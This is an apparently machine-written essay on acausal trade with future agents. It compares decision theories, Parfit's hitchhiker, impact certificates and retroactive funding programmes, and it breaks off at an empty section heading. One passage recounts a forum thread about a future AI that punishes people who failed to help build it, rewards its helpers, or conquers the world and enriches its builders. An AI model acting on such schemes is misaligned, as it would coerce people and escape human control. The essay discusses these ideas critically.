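# Acausal trade with future agents, and how it differs from ordinary trade on an expected future

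## What it means to trade with someone who does not exist yet

A trade is an exchange in which each party gives something up and ends up better off, by its own standards, than it would have been without the exchange. Usually both parties are alive at the time, but some exchanges stretch over decades. For example, lenders pay for a harbour today, and people not yet born will repay them or their heirs from the harbour dues. In such exchanges, the *earlier party* acts now, and the *later party* exists later and may repay.

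The harbour loan is a *causal trade*, in which each side's act brings about the other's. The lenders lend because courts will hold the town to its contract, and the town pays because a default would ruin its credit. Contact between the parties can also make a trade causal, and so can design, where the earlier party builds the later one to keep its side of the deal.

In an *acausal trade*, at least one side acts because the other has predicted its decision or mirrors it, not because of what the act will cause. The LessWrong forum's encyclopedia entry *Acausal Trade* describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate or affect each other. The trade does not depend on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement.

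The standard illustration is a game between twins. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms, each choosing to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Neither choice affects the other, but the twins know they reason alike, so each knows the other will reach the same conclusion. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) extends the idea to agents in parts of a large universe that have no causal contact. One agent's cooperation is evidence that similar agents elsewhere cooperate, and all of them can gain.

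### Influence runs forward only

Parties to an acausal trade can have more or less contact with each other. In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) distinguished a copy of yourself in the next room, whom you will meet after you have both chosen, from a copy in the next universe, whom you will never meet. He called only the second case "fully" acausal. A reader replied that the first case is mostly not acausal, because the copies' later dealings dominate it.

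A later party benefits from help given today and may be able to tell from records who helped, but nothing it does can affect whether they helped. It therefore fits neither of Armstrong's cases. If the earlier party is still alive, repayment can make her old age more comfortable, but it cannot cause her to have helped. The philosopher John Rawls met the same asymmetry when he imagined the members of one generation agreeing on how much to save for the next. Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* quotes him: "Either earlier generations have saved or they have not." The people making the agreement cannot change this, so unless they care about their successors, they have no reason to agree to save anything.

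The two sides of the exchange reason differently. An earlier party who expects the later one to reward its helpers can help in order to bring about the reward. The later party cannot reason this way, because it has already received the help. It may still have ordinary reasons to reward her, such as a court, or a still later party whose help it wants for itself, and then the trade is causal on both sides. The trade is acausal when the later party has no such reasons and rewards the earlier one because she helped after predicting that it would reward her.

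### Four rules for choosing

Could it make sense to pay at that point? The answer depends on one's theory of rational choice, and four proposals matter here.

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. She holds fixed everything her act cannot influence, including any prediction someone has already made about her. She defects against her twin because defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does.

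Under *evidential decision theory*, she chooses the act that would be the best news. She cooperates with her twin because her cooperating is a sign that the twin cooperates too. This rule has an awkward result if smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the standard reading of the theory, she then gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though quitting would do nothing to prevent cancer.

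Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, in which an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would have the best results wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. Such an agent cooperates with her twin, who runs the same procedure. She smokes in the lesion case, because a lesion neither runs nor predicts her procedure.

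*Updateless choice* goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). The agent follows the policy that would have looked best before she learned her situation, where a policy is a plan that assigns an act to everything she might observe. Dai's test case is a coin toss run by a very good predictor. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. With a fair coin and a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, so the updateless agent pays on heads, even though she already knows that she will get nothing for it.

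The last two proposals overlap a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory in which agents choose among policies as well.

### Paying after the ride

The simplest case of paying for a benefit already received comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he can get his money. But he knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and that once he is home, paying will be worse for him. So he knows that he would break the promise. He cannot lie convincingly, so the driver can see this too, and he spends the night in the desert.

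Yudkowsky and Soares raised the stakes so that the stranded man will die without a ride, a loss they set at $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Suppose she is equally accurate about honest and dishonest answers. A man who would pay gets a ride 99 times in 100 and pays $1,000 each time; once in 100 she misjudges him and he dies. His average loss is $10,990. A man who would not pay fools her once in 100 and otherwise dies, for an average loss of $990,000.

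The driver does not have to be nearly that accurate. At these stakes, the man who would pay comes out ahead if she is right more than about 50.03 percent of the time. Yudkowsky makes the same point without the arithmetic in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*: a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is enough to make the problem matter. He also notes that this driver, unlike the predictors in most such puzzles, has a motive anyone can understand, because she wants her fare.

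Now put the man in the city, safe, in front of the cash machine.

- **Causal decision theory:** he keeps the money. Nothing he does in the city can put him back in the desert.
- **Evidential decision theory:** he keeps the money. He can already see that he is safe, so paying would bring no further good news about his rescue.
- **Functional decision theory:** he pays. The output of his procedure at the cash machine is also what the driver read in his face, so he compares a world where he pays and got the ride with a world where he refuses and probably did not.
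- **Updateless choice:** he pays. "If I find myself in the city, pay" was part of the best plan before the driver stopped, and his arrival does not change the plan.

A man stranded in the desert who follows causal or evidential decision theory and thinks ahead knows that he won't pay his driver once he reaches the city. He therefore cannot honestly promise to pay, and he almost always dies in the desert.

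Nobody disputes that it would be better to be the sort of man who pays, but people disagree about whether the payment itself is rational. Parfit argued that, on the theory that each person has most reason to do what is best for himself, it is rational to make oneself trustworthy but irrational to do the costly thing a trustworthy person does. The stranded man also cannot solve his problem by deciding on the spot to keep his promise, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. Yudkowsky and Soares find Parfit's conclusion unstable because, they argue, if it is rational to bind oneself in advance to an act, it should be rational to act as though one had. Schwarz, reviewing their paper in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is unpersuaded. In a game with the same structure as the hitchhiker's, he considers it rational to make the choice that leaves most of the people who make it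 poorer. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* interprets the payment as cooperation with the man's past self, which requires no new theory of rational choice.

The stranded man is like a later party in one respect, since he receives the benefit first and pays afterwards. But he is present when the driver decides, and she can see his disposition in his face. When the later party does not exist yet, the earlier party has to find other evidence of that party's disposition, if there is any.

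### The running example

Suppose helping costs the earlier party $10,000 and brings the later party $100,000, and repayment moves $20,000 from the later party to the earlier. Three outcomes matter.

| Outcome | Earlier party | Later party |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 0 |
| Help without repayment | −10 | +100 |
| Help with repayment | +10 | +80 |

Both parties do better with help and repayment than with no help. An earlier party that cares only about its own return will help if it thinks repayment is more likely than not. Repayment is the difficulty, because the later party chooses after it has received the help, when it can either keep 100 or repay and keep 80.

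How does the 20 reach someone who may be long dead? If she is still alive, the later party can simply pay her, as a graduate might repay the patron who covered his fees. The two can usually find each other in that case, and most such arrangements are causal trades. After her death the later party can pay her heirs. Or it can spend the 20 on something she valued, say by protecting a forest she loved. (She might also sell her claim during her lifetime to someone who expects to collect on it, which is a matter of ordinary markets.)

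Whether a payment after death benefits her depends on what counts as a person's interests. Parfit distinguishes the view that only happiness counts from the view that a person's life goes better when her desires are fulfilled. On the first view, money that reaches her grandchildren after she dies benefits her only through the comfort she took in expecting it. On the second, it can be better for her that things go well for the people she loves, as she wanted. The trade can work on either view as long as she cares, when she decides whether to help, about what happens after her death, and people do care about such things. LessWrong's entry gives a similar answer to the objection that nobody could care about a trading partner she will never meet, pointing out that people already worry about strangers in distant countries and even about the sufferings of the long dead.

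Choices made today often shape the later party, which this report has so far treated as fixed, with its own wants and resources. They may determine whether it exists at all, as when a couple decides whether to have a child, or what it values, as when a founder writes the charter of a charity that will outlive her. They may also determine what resources reach it, and it can repay only from those.

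The hitchhiker story leaves out nearly all of this. The driver decides whether the man survives, but she does not influence what he wants or how much money he has in the bank. Formal models tend to leave it out too. In the simplest model in Armstrong's *Acausal trade: Introduction* (2017), agents sit in separate rooms and never meet, and each exists with a given probability. Armstrong lists trade before existence among the topics he sets aside.

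These complications affect how to read the table. If refusing to help means the later party will never exist, then nobody receives the 0 in the first row, and it is no longer obvious what the 100 should be compared with. If the earlier party can shape what the later one wants, she may be able to make it want to repay her. She would then be relying more on how she shaped it than on a prediction of what it will freely choose.

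Two questions remain open. The first is whether the earlier party, when she spends her 10, is relying on a probability she has formed from her evidence or on something that tracks what the later party will actually decide. The second is what reason the later party has to hand over 20 when it already has the 100 and will keep it whatever it does.

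## Ordinary trade on an expected future as a sufficient account

The earlier party in the running example can decide whether to help without knowing how the later party reasons, because she needs only a probability that it will repay. A *present expectation* is a probability for a future event, formed from evidence available now. Banks make loans and people plant orchards on the basis of present expectations. If such expectations also explain why anyone would help a party that does not exist yet, we do not need a further theory of acausal trade.

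### Pricing a payment that may never come

An investor can put a price today on a payment that may come later. She multiplies the payment by the chance that it arrives and discounts the result for the wait. If several payments may come, she adds them up:

price today = the sum, over every future year t, of p(t) × x(t) / (1 + r)^t

Here x(t) is the payment in year t, p(t) is the probability that it arrives, and r is the yearly return she could earn elsewhere. (A cautious investor would pay somewhat less.)

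With no wait, the formula gives the running example's threshold of one half. The threshold rises quickly with waiting. If repayment comes in 20 years and the earlier party could earn 3 percent a year elsewhere, the 20 is worth about 11 today, and she has to be about 90 percent sure of getting it. After 24 years, even a certain 20 is worth less than the 10 she spends. The later party might pay more than 20, but at 3 percent even its whole benefit of 100 is worth less than 10 today if repayment is more than 78 years away. The same calculation applies to an earlier party who wants a forest protected in the distant future, because she could put her 10 in a trust for the forest and let the money grow.

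The formula does not depend on why the later party reciprocates. A 60 percent chance of reciprocation is worth the same to the earlier party whether it comes from a court, a habit or an unusual theory of rational choice. An earlier party who follows causal decision theory can therefore have good reason to help a later party that follows functional decision theory. Any acausal part of the trade lies in the later party's reasons for reciprocating.

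### What makes repayment likely

A court could give the later party a reason to repay. Suppose the later party expects a court to enforce the debt of 20 with probability q, and to add 5 in costs if it does. Defaulting then costs it 25q on average, so it repays if q is at least 80 percent. But a court can enforce a debt only against a defendant that owns property and is legally responsible for its debts. A town can owe a debt taken on by a council whose members died long ago, because the law treats it as the same town. The law could treat new kinds of party in the same way. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues for giving advanced AI systems the ability to make contracts, hold property and bring claims against people who interfere with them unreasonably.

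Reputation can give the later party a reason to repay without a court, provided it expects to need help again. Suppose each round of help brings it 100, repaying leaves it with 80, and nobody helps a party that has once defaulted. If the chance of a further round is always d, a party that always repays can expect 80/(1 − d) in total, while a party that defaults gets 100 and then nothing. Repaying is better if d is more than 20 percent. This condition is easy to meet, but it fails for a party that knows it will never need help again.

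The earlier party may also be able to design the later one, say by writing a pension for early donors into a charity's charter. She then expects repayment for the same reason she expects any other tool she makes to work.

### Generations that overlap

Reputation can also pass along a chain of people, none of whom lives to see the whole chain. The classic treatment is Paul Samuelson's consumption-loan model of 1958. People in the model work for two periods and retire for a third, but a two-period version is enough here.

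Suppose the young bake two loaves each, the old bake none, and bread does not keep. Everyone would rather eat one loaf when young and one when old than eat both when young. No two people alive can arrange this with a loan. The old cannot borrow, because they will be dead when the loan falls due. The young all want to lend, but the people who could repay them are not born yet.

Samuelson's solution is money. Suppose the first old generation holds 100 paper notes. Each of 100 young people trades a loaf for a note, and in old age spends the note on a loaf baked by someone younger. Everyone now eats one loaf in each period. If each generation is 10 percent larger than the last, 110 young people offer 110 loaves for the 100 notes, so a note that cost one loaf buys 1.1. Savers earn 10 percent, the growth rate of the population, although nobody has invested in anything.

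In this model, the later party pays for help that someone else received, because it wants its own successors to treat it the same way. Each exchange is a causal trade between people who meet, but it depends on what they expect the next generation to do. If the young come to believe that the next generation will refuse the notes, they refuse them too. The trade also fails if everyone knows which generation will be the last. The young of that generation would not give up bread for notes they can never spend, the generation before would foresee this and refuse the notes as well, and so on back to the first.

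The chain is weaker in the running example than in the bread example. Suppose a later party that has repaid its 20 can then help a successor at a cost of 10 and collect 20 in turn, for a net gain of 10. If successors deal only with parties that have paid their debts, the later party saves 20 by defaulting and loses only that 10, so it defaults. The chain holds only if the party would lose more than 20 by defaulting, for instance because it will need care in its own old age.

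Another problem for markets is that people cannot trade before they are born. David Cass and Karl Shell analysed this in their 1983 paper on "sunspots", their name for random events that affect nobody's resources or tastes. If everyone could trade before such an event, it would make no difference to what anyone consumes. But people born after the event cannot have insured against it, so it can change who gets what.

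The same restriction matters for repayment. If the earlier party thinks repayment of 20 is only 40 percent likely, her expected return is 8, which does not cover her 10. The later party cannot offer her more, because it does not exist when she decides. If it could, it would gladly promise 30. If that promise were just as credible, her expected return would rise to 12, and the later party would still keep 70. Today's price for its repayment comes entirely from the guesses of people alive today.

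### Selling good deeds to later buyers

An *impact certificate* is a tradable claim to the credit for a good deed, which a later funder may buy. Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* compares the idea to venture capital for charity. It works as follows:

1. The founder of a charitable project sells shares in it.
2. Investors who expect the project to succeed buy the shares, and their money pays for the work.
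3. The project succeeds or fails.
4. If a funder likes the result, it buys the certificate from the investors.

In the running example, an investor puts up the 10, the project does 100 worth of good by the funder's standards, and the funder pays 20 for the credit.

*Certificates of impact* points out that buying a certificate is less of a commitment if the buyer can resell it. A funder who sees a good deal can also take it without worrying that it might suit somebody else better. In trade across generations, resale also means that the earlier party doesn't have to wait. She can sell her certificate to a younger investor, who can sell it again, and each of them needs only a view about the next buyer.

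The price depends on what funders will pay, which may differ from the good a project does. A certificate cannot be worth less than zero. Suppose a project is equally likely to do good worth 40 or harm worth 100, and a funder will pay 30 for a success. The certificate is worth 15 today, although the project does net harm worth 30 on average. A funder can avoid encouraging such gambles by judging projects on what was foreseeable at the start, but only if investors expect it to do so.

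An early, small-scale attempt to buy past deeds began in 2015, when Paul Christiano and Katja Grace decided to explore funding good projects after the fact, as Hoffman recounts in *Minimum viable impact purchases*. Hoffman liked the arrangement because he could accept money for past work without promising anything about the future. The private funder in *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* relied on buyers who had yet to appear. This funder made one-year grants, usually of $14,000 to $20,000, and announced plans to sell the credit for the successful ones once a market for certificates existed.

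Christopher King's *Acausal Now* proposes the boldest version, which is to sell deeds to aliens whom humanity has not met. Suppose people think that aliens might like giant cubes. They build some now and issue certificates for them. The certificates trade at a price that reflects how much aliens may one day pay, with a discount for the wait. Traders also allow for the chance that the certificates end up worthless because there are no aliens or the aliens don't want cubes. Someone who doubts that aliens exist can still profit by buying after news that should excite the enthusiasts and selling once the price has risen. If humanity meets many civilisations, only one of them has to want the cubes for the certificates to have value.

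King also suggests hedging. In the running example, suppose the earlier party puts the chance of repayment at 60 percent and the prediction market price implies the same probability. A contract that pays 1 if the later party does not repay then costs 0.4, and she buys twenty for 8. Together with the 10 she spends on the help, that makes 18. She receives 20 whether or not the later party repays, from either the repayment or the contracts, so she is sure to gain 2. The hedge requires someone to take the other side of the bet and a date on which it settles.

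The aliens affect today's price only through people's guesses about them, so the bargains King calls "retrocausal" involve no backward causation. The weak point is that the aliens may not pay, since the cubes will already be standing when they arrive. King admits that they might find the certificates silly. Discussing another of his schemes, a trade with fictional characters, he said that the enforcement mechanism is in principle keeping one's promises, or rather the ability of agents to predict each other's honesty, but the aliens have made no promise.

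### What retroactive funders have paid

Real programmes have mostly used funders who announced themselves in advance. In 2023 the blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets ran a test, promising at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*, investors funded 18 projects. Some collapsed and their investors lost everything, while others rose in value far more than investors had predicted. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, rated its 2023 impact certificates 7 out of 10 in its own review.

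A larger attempt followed with the blog's 2024 grants. Judges gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, and Manifund offered the remaining applicants a place in an impact market. Five funders, including the next year's round of the same grants, promised to award prizes a year later. Manifund estimated that together they spent roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, but that was their whole budget, not money set aside for prizes. Some people have since become less enthusiastic about special instruments. *What happened to impact markets* suggests that charitable projects could incorporate as ordinary companies. Early backers would buy shares, and large funders would later pay the company a prize for good work.

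Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has paid out much larger sums in its own token, OP. Its second round distributed 10 million OP to 195 projects and people, according to FAUN.dev's *RetroPGF Round 2 Results*. Cervone reports that 79 of about 130 applicants shared 8 million OP in the fifth round. Optimism's *Collective Year 3 Budget Update and Year 4 Budget Outlook* gives a total of 26.4 million OP for the year that included the fifth round and describes a move from periodic rounds to continuous rewards.

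Cervone found that more than 50 projects made their code public in order to apply for the fourth round, which suggests that the prospect of payment changed what people did beforehand. Activity also rose among projects that Optimism had paid in the third round, but it was rising on similar networks too, so he could not isolate the effect of the money. Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* cites the programme's "unclear ROI" (return on investment) in setting the next season's budgets. Its *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* then lists the programme as paused. Anyone who had kept working in the hope of another round was left waiting, a risk that a sensible estimate of future payment would have included.

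*RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers* describes Optimism's first round as rewarding work that people had done before any formal incentives existed. Optimism was therefore a later party paying for help that it had never promised to reward. But it had an ordinary reason to pay, because it wanted to show future contributors that useful work would bring them a profit.

### "Why is this acausal?"

The LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd* contains a direct case for ordinary trade. The thread was about *AI-Box Experiment*, an xkcd webcomic published on 21 November 2014 with a joke about a superintelligent AI in a box. Much of the thread concerned a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who failed to help create it. One commenter proposed a more cheerful version, in which the AI rewards people who do what it wants now.

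The commenter FiftyTwo asked what incentive the AI would have to reward people who had already helped. TobyBartels replied that people will help if they have good reason to expect a reward, so it is good for the AI that they have that reason. Since they can have it only if the AI really does reward them, TobyBartels concluded, "So it will." This moves rather quickly from what would be good for the AI to what the AI will do, which was the point in question.

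DanArmak asked, "Why is this acausal?" He gave three examples that looked to him like ordinary action on expected value. He might buy shares in a company that builds an AI and then shares the profits. He might help the AI in some other way, believing that it will reward him. Or he might expect an AI to conquer the world and give all wealth to its builders, and so want to be one of them.

Joshua Fox, who by his own account wrote LessWrong's article on acausal trade, answered that shareholders receive their money because a legal system enforces their rights. He asked what happens if the later agent cannot bind itself in advance, for example because it does not exist yet. Once it exists, the favour is in the past and repaying it brings no benefit. An AI that is friendly to all humanity might even prefer to spread its resources evenly rather than favour its helpers. Fox proposed that if two agents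 can each model the other well enough to prove things about it, each does best by doing what the other wants. He added that this holds in the limit of perfect knowledge and infinite computing power, but depends on many assumptions in real life.

DanArmak objected that he would build the AI to reward its builders, as he would build any other tool to do what he wanted, and that this requires no acausal trade. He then asked what the acausal argument adds, but Fox did not reply. DanArmak wanted to know whether it implies that people should help even if their help makes no difference to whether the AI gets built, or that they should help more or in other situations.

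DanArmak is right about people who write the AI's goals, because they can rely on their own design. His account has more trouble with his second example, someone who supplies the builders with electricity. She has no say over the goals, and if no contract covers her either, she needs some other reason to believe the AI will reward her. She can use expected-value reasoning to decide how to act on that belief, but not to justify it.

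### Acausal trade as an edge case

Another LessWrong commenter had gone further in June 2012, in a discussion of whether AIs that trade acausally would all end up acting on the same combined goals. The commenter replied that ordinary trade raises the same question, since perfect bargaining leads the parties to maximise a single measure of welfare, with weights that depend on what each of them owned at the start. People who trade face to face also have to model each other from prior knowledge. The commenter concluded that "'Acausal' economics is just an edge case of normal economics."

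The reply relies on the Coase theorem. According to *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025), the theorem is that resources move to the people who value them most, whoever owns them at first, if property rights are well defined and the parties can negotiate freely. In the 2014 thread on *Todays xkcd*, a commenter called bogus similarly suggested that agents might make exactly those acausal trades that are efficient, but admitted not having studied the matter in detail.

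Help in the running example is efficient, and two people who could negotiate would probably agree on it, but the earlier and later parties cannot negotiate. The theorem describes what would happen if they could, so it cannot show that they will reach the efficient outcome without negotiating.

The comparison is right that prediction alone does not distinguish acausal trade from ordinary trade. Even someone who puts a coin in a vending machine predicts that it will deliver, and its owner installed it because he predicted that people would buy. The exchange is ordinary trade because the coin causes the machine to release the drink, and because an owner whose machines keep the money without delivering loses customers. A later party who already has the 100 may face nothing comparable.

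### What expected repayment leaves unexplained

The ordinary account is nearly complete for the earlier party. She can use it to decide when to help, how much a claim on the later party is worth, and how to sell or hedge that claim. It also covers every programme described above, including the payments for work that nobody had promised to reward.

Ordinary trade on an expected future doesn't explain repayment once the usual reasons to repay are removed. Suppose no court will hear the case, the later party needs no further help, no successor will judge it by its record, nobody built it to repay, and it follows causal decision theory. It will keep the 20, and if she knows all this, she should put the probability of repayment near zero. A claim on the later party is then worth almost nothing, so she does not help. She misses a gain of 10 and the later party misses a gain of 80. Pricing the claim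 accurately gives the later party no way to avoid this loss. If a later party in the same position would repay, it must have another reason, such as functional decision theory, updateless choice or a moral duty.

Where her probability comes from also matters. Suppose she has studied many parties like this one, found that 60 percent of them repay, and helps on that basis. She would have helped this one whether or not it was going to repay, so repaying only leaves it 20 worse off than a party that took the same help and kept the money. The later party's repayment can be part of an exchange for her help only if her evidence would have been different had it decided differently.

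## What counts as information about the actual future

The earlier party has *information about the actual future* if her forecast today would have been different had the later party decided the other way. Otherwise, she is trading on a present expectation.

A forecast can be accurate without containing information about what a particular party will do. Suppose 95 of every 100 later parties repay. A forecaster who always predicts repayment is right 95 percent of the time, but she makes the same forecast for the five who keep the money. Another forecaster examines each party and correctly judges 70 percent of the repayers and 70 percent of the defaulters. She makes more mistakes, but her forecast depends on which party she is examining.

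Whether an earlier forecast would have been different if the later party had decided differently depends on how one imagines that other decision. Followers of causal decision theory imagine the later party changing its mind at the last second on a stray impulse, with everything before that moment unchanged. A forecast from decades earlier would then be the same, unless news can travel back in time. Followers of functional decision theory imagine the later party reasoning differently from the start and so arriving at a different policy, in which case a forecast based on its reasoning could have been different too.

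### When a policy of repaying is worth having

Let h1 be the chance that the later party gets help if its policy is to repay, and h0 the chance if its policy is to keep everything. Help brings it 100 and repayment costs it 20. With a policy of repaying it can expect 80 × h1, and with a policy of keeping everything it can expect 100 × h0. Repaying is the better policy if 80 × h1 is larger than 100 × h0, which is the same as

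(h1 − h0) × 100 > h1 × 20

The left side is the value of the extra help that the policy attracts. The right side is what the later party gives up on average by repaying, since it repays only if someone has helped it. The difference h1 − h0 is the *sensitivity* of help to the later party's policy.

| Case | h1 | h0 | Policy of repaying | Policy of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 1 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
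| Fair prediction | 0.7 | 0.5 | 56 | 50 |
| Weak prediction | 0.6 | 0.5 | 48 | 50 |
| Help given regardless | 1 | 1 | 80 | 100 |

If half of the parties that keep the money get help anyway, a policy of repaying is worth having only if it raises the chance of help above 62.5 percent. The party with weak prediction could still gain by repaying less. A policy of repaying 15 would bring it 51 on average if helpers responded just as strongly. They might not, because an earlier party that spends 10 to get back 15 has to be two-thirds sure of repayment rather than half sure.

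In the last row, the earlier party's bet can still be sound if enough later parties repay, but a later party with a policy of repaying loses 20 and gains nothing from the policy.

A forecast also has to change what the earlier party does. If she would estimate a 90 percent chance of repayment for a party that will repay and 70 percent for one that won't, she has some information about the actual future, but she would help either one.

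How much a forecast matters therefore depends on how trustworthy later parties are in general. Take a method that correctly identifies 70 percent of repayers and 70 percent of defaulters. If half of all later parties repay, the earlier party helps those who pass and turns away those who fail, so h1 is 0.7 and h0 is 0.3. Repaying is then the better policy, with an expected payoff of 56 against 30. With half repaying, any method that is right more than about 56 percent of the time would also make repaying the better policy. If 95 percent repay, even a party that fails the examination is about 89 percent likely to repay, so the earlier party helps everyone and the sensitivity falls to zero. If only 5 percent repay, she helps nobody, and the sensitivity is again zero. With this method, repaying is the better policy only if between 30 and 70 percent of later parties repay.

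### Cultures and charters

Today's evidence can be correlated with a later decision because both have the same cause. Stern gives the example of sunscreen and ice cream in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. Sales of both rise and fall together because they depend on the weather. Once you know the weather, sales of one don't help you predict sales of the other. In the usual jargon, the weather *screens off* one from the other.

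Culture can make forecasts correlate with repayment in the same way. Suppose half of all later parties come from a grateful culture, where 90 percent repay, and half from an ungrateful one, where 20 percent do. The earlier party knows which culture a later party comes from, so she helps only those from the grateful one. Across both cultures, about 82 percent of repayers get help and only 11 percent of defaulters do, which looks like a large reward for repaying.

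Parties in the grateful culture get help and parties in the ungrateful culture don't, whether or not they repay. So h1 and h0 are equal for a party that knows which culture it comes from. Like the lesion in the smoking case, the culture makes a decision more likely without predicting how anyone will reason. The forecast gives such a party no reason to repay under causal, evidential or functional decision theory.

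A designer's plans work like a culture if they only make repayment more likely, but sometimes they determine whether it happens. Suppose a founder publishes a charter that obliges future trustees to reward the volunteers who set up her charity, and the trustees always follow the charter. Trustees who kept the money would have had a different charter, and the volunteers would have read that one instead, so h1 is 1 and h0 is 0. But the trustees have nothing to decide. The founder chose between a clause worth 80 to the charity and a clause worth nothing, and she chose the first for the ordinary causal reason that volunteers would read it.

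### Working through the later party's reasoning

The earlier party might instead reproduce the later party's reasoning, either by simulating it or by proving from the later party's program that it will repay anyone the records list as a helper. Her result would match the later party's decision for the same reason that two working calculators agree. If the reasoning led to keeping the money, her simulation or proof would show that.

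Acausal trade with a later party depends on evidence that reflects the party's own deliberation. Once a party learns about its own culture, its choice to repay or not makes no difference to a forecast based on that culture. But its choice is still linked to a good simulation of it, because the simulation contains the same deliberation. Even so, a follower of evidential decision theory keeps the money once it has the 100, as in the hitchhiker case.

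A rough model can be enough, but it has to include the steps that settle the matter. Imagine two possible later parties that both value honesty and both plan far ahead. One regards an unrequested favour as a debt and the other does not. If the earlier party models only their honesty and their planning, she makes the same forecast for both, and her model is no better than an average over similar parties. (Whether people could model a mind much more capable than their own in the necessary detail is a separate difficulty.)

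A proof also applies only to the program it is about. Since the later party does not exist yet, the earlier party has to estimate which program people will run. Suppose she proves that a certain program would repay, and she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that people will run it, whatever she does. Her expected return is at least 14, so she helps. If she had proved that the program would not repay, the chance of repayment would have been at most 30 percent, and she would have refused. So h1 is 1 and h0 is 0 for that program, even though she is only 70 percent confident that people will run it.

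She combines a present expectation (her 70 percent) with information about what the program would decide (her proof). If she gave the program only a 10 percent chance, its policy would affect her choice only if the other likely programs were almost evenly split between repaying and keeping the money.

### News from the future

Cultures, charters and models all exist before the later party decides, so its decision does not cause the forecast, whereas with true foreknowledge it would. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge about the future that is caused by the future events themselves. He has ordinary knowledge that it will snow in Toronto next winter, but he would have foreknowledge if a time traveller who had seen the snow told him about it. He adds that even someone who thinks this is impossible can allow that it might be rational to take the possibility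 seriously.

Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problem for causal decision theory, though many philosophers have thought it creates a special one. In one of his cases, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains the year's most popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either gift. The sticker doesn't affect who opens which gift. An oracle who sees the future tells you that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy.

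Under causal decision theory, you have no reason to put the sticker on your own gift, even though it is tempting, because the sticker cannot change what Santa has packed. Gallow asks us to imagine that your sister has the sticker and has to pay $90 to put it on her own gift, while you can see inside both. If hers contains the toy, she would have had it without paying, and if it contains coal, the sticker will not help. She controls what she has reason to believe about the gifts but not what is in them. Gallow reaches the same verdict when somebody has merely predicted the choice, so the verdict does not depend on the oracle.

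Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015), uses causal diagrams to analyse choices that involve crystal balls or time travellers. As Gallow works out, Hitchcock's rule favours putting the sticker on your own gift. The disagreement comes from the order of two steps:

- **Causal decision theory:** you take in the oracle's news first. Either the toy and the sticker both go to you, or they both go to your sister. Then you ask what moving the sticker would change, and the answer is nothing.
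- **Hitchcock's rule:** you first suppose that the sticker is on your own gift, which leaves the toy equally likely to be in either one. Then you take in the news and conclude that the toy is yours.

Price (2011) raises a deeper problem in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. In his example, you can bet on a fair coin, and a winning bet pays $100 on heads or $50 on tails. Satan, who can see the future, truthfully tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99 percent of the time. A bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25 if you go by the coin's chances, but they are worth about $1 and $49.50 if you go by what Satan told you.

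The philosopher David Lewis, who defended causal decision theory, held that news of this kind should override known chances. Price argues that if you are also free not to bet, Lewis's version of the theory still recommends heads, because the news concerns only what happens if you bet. To fix this, Price ties causation to what an agent's acts are evidence for, from the agent's own point of view. If he is right, and a near-infallible predictor foresaw that a later party would repay help, that party might count the repayment as a cause of the help, in which case some acausal trades would be causal.

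Gallow's rule for such bets is to hold fixed whatever the choice does not influence, including how the coin lands. Under this rule, anyone offered Price's coin who thinks she is more than about 34 percent likely to bet should choose tails. This removes much of the conflict but makes the advice depend on what she expects to do.

Stern's case of a future medical test is closer to the later party's position. In it, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs. You would enjoy smoking, and an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you should smoke, since your lungs will blacken whatever you do. Gallow adds the assumption that almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs, and thinks that smoking would be a fatal mistake. Knowing that your lungs will blacken doesn't mean you know that they will blacken *whatever you do*. If you smoke and the oracle is right, they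 blacken because you smoked.

Suppose an oracle sees the later party repay and tells the earlier party, who helps for that reason. Repayment is then one of the causes of the help, so this is a causal trade, although half of it runs backwards in time. The later party already has the 100. If it follows Stern's reasoning about the lungs, it treats the help as settled and keeps the 20. By Gallow's method, it also has to consider that if it is going to repay, keeping the 20 would have prevented the help.

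Let q be the probability the later party assigns to keeping the money. With a nearly perfect oracle, repaying is worth 80 by Gallow's method. Keeping the money is worth 100 × q, because the party ends up with 100 if the oracle has made a mistake and with nothing otherwise. The party should therefore repay unless it is more than 80 percent sure that it won't. It is odd for the advice to depend on the party's guess about what it will do, and Gallow considers this a flaw in causal decision theory. The flaw is an old one that also appears in puzzles without an oracle.

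### Trades without contact

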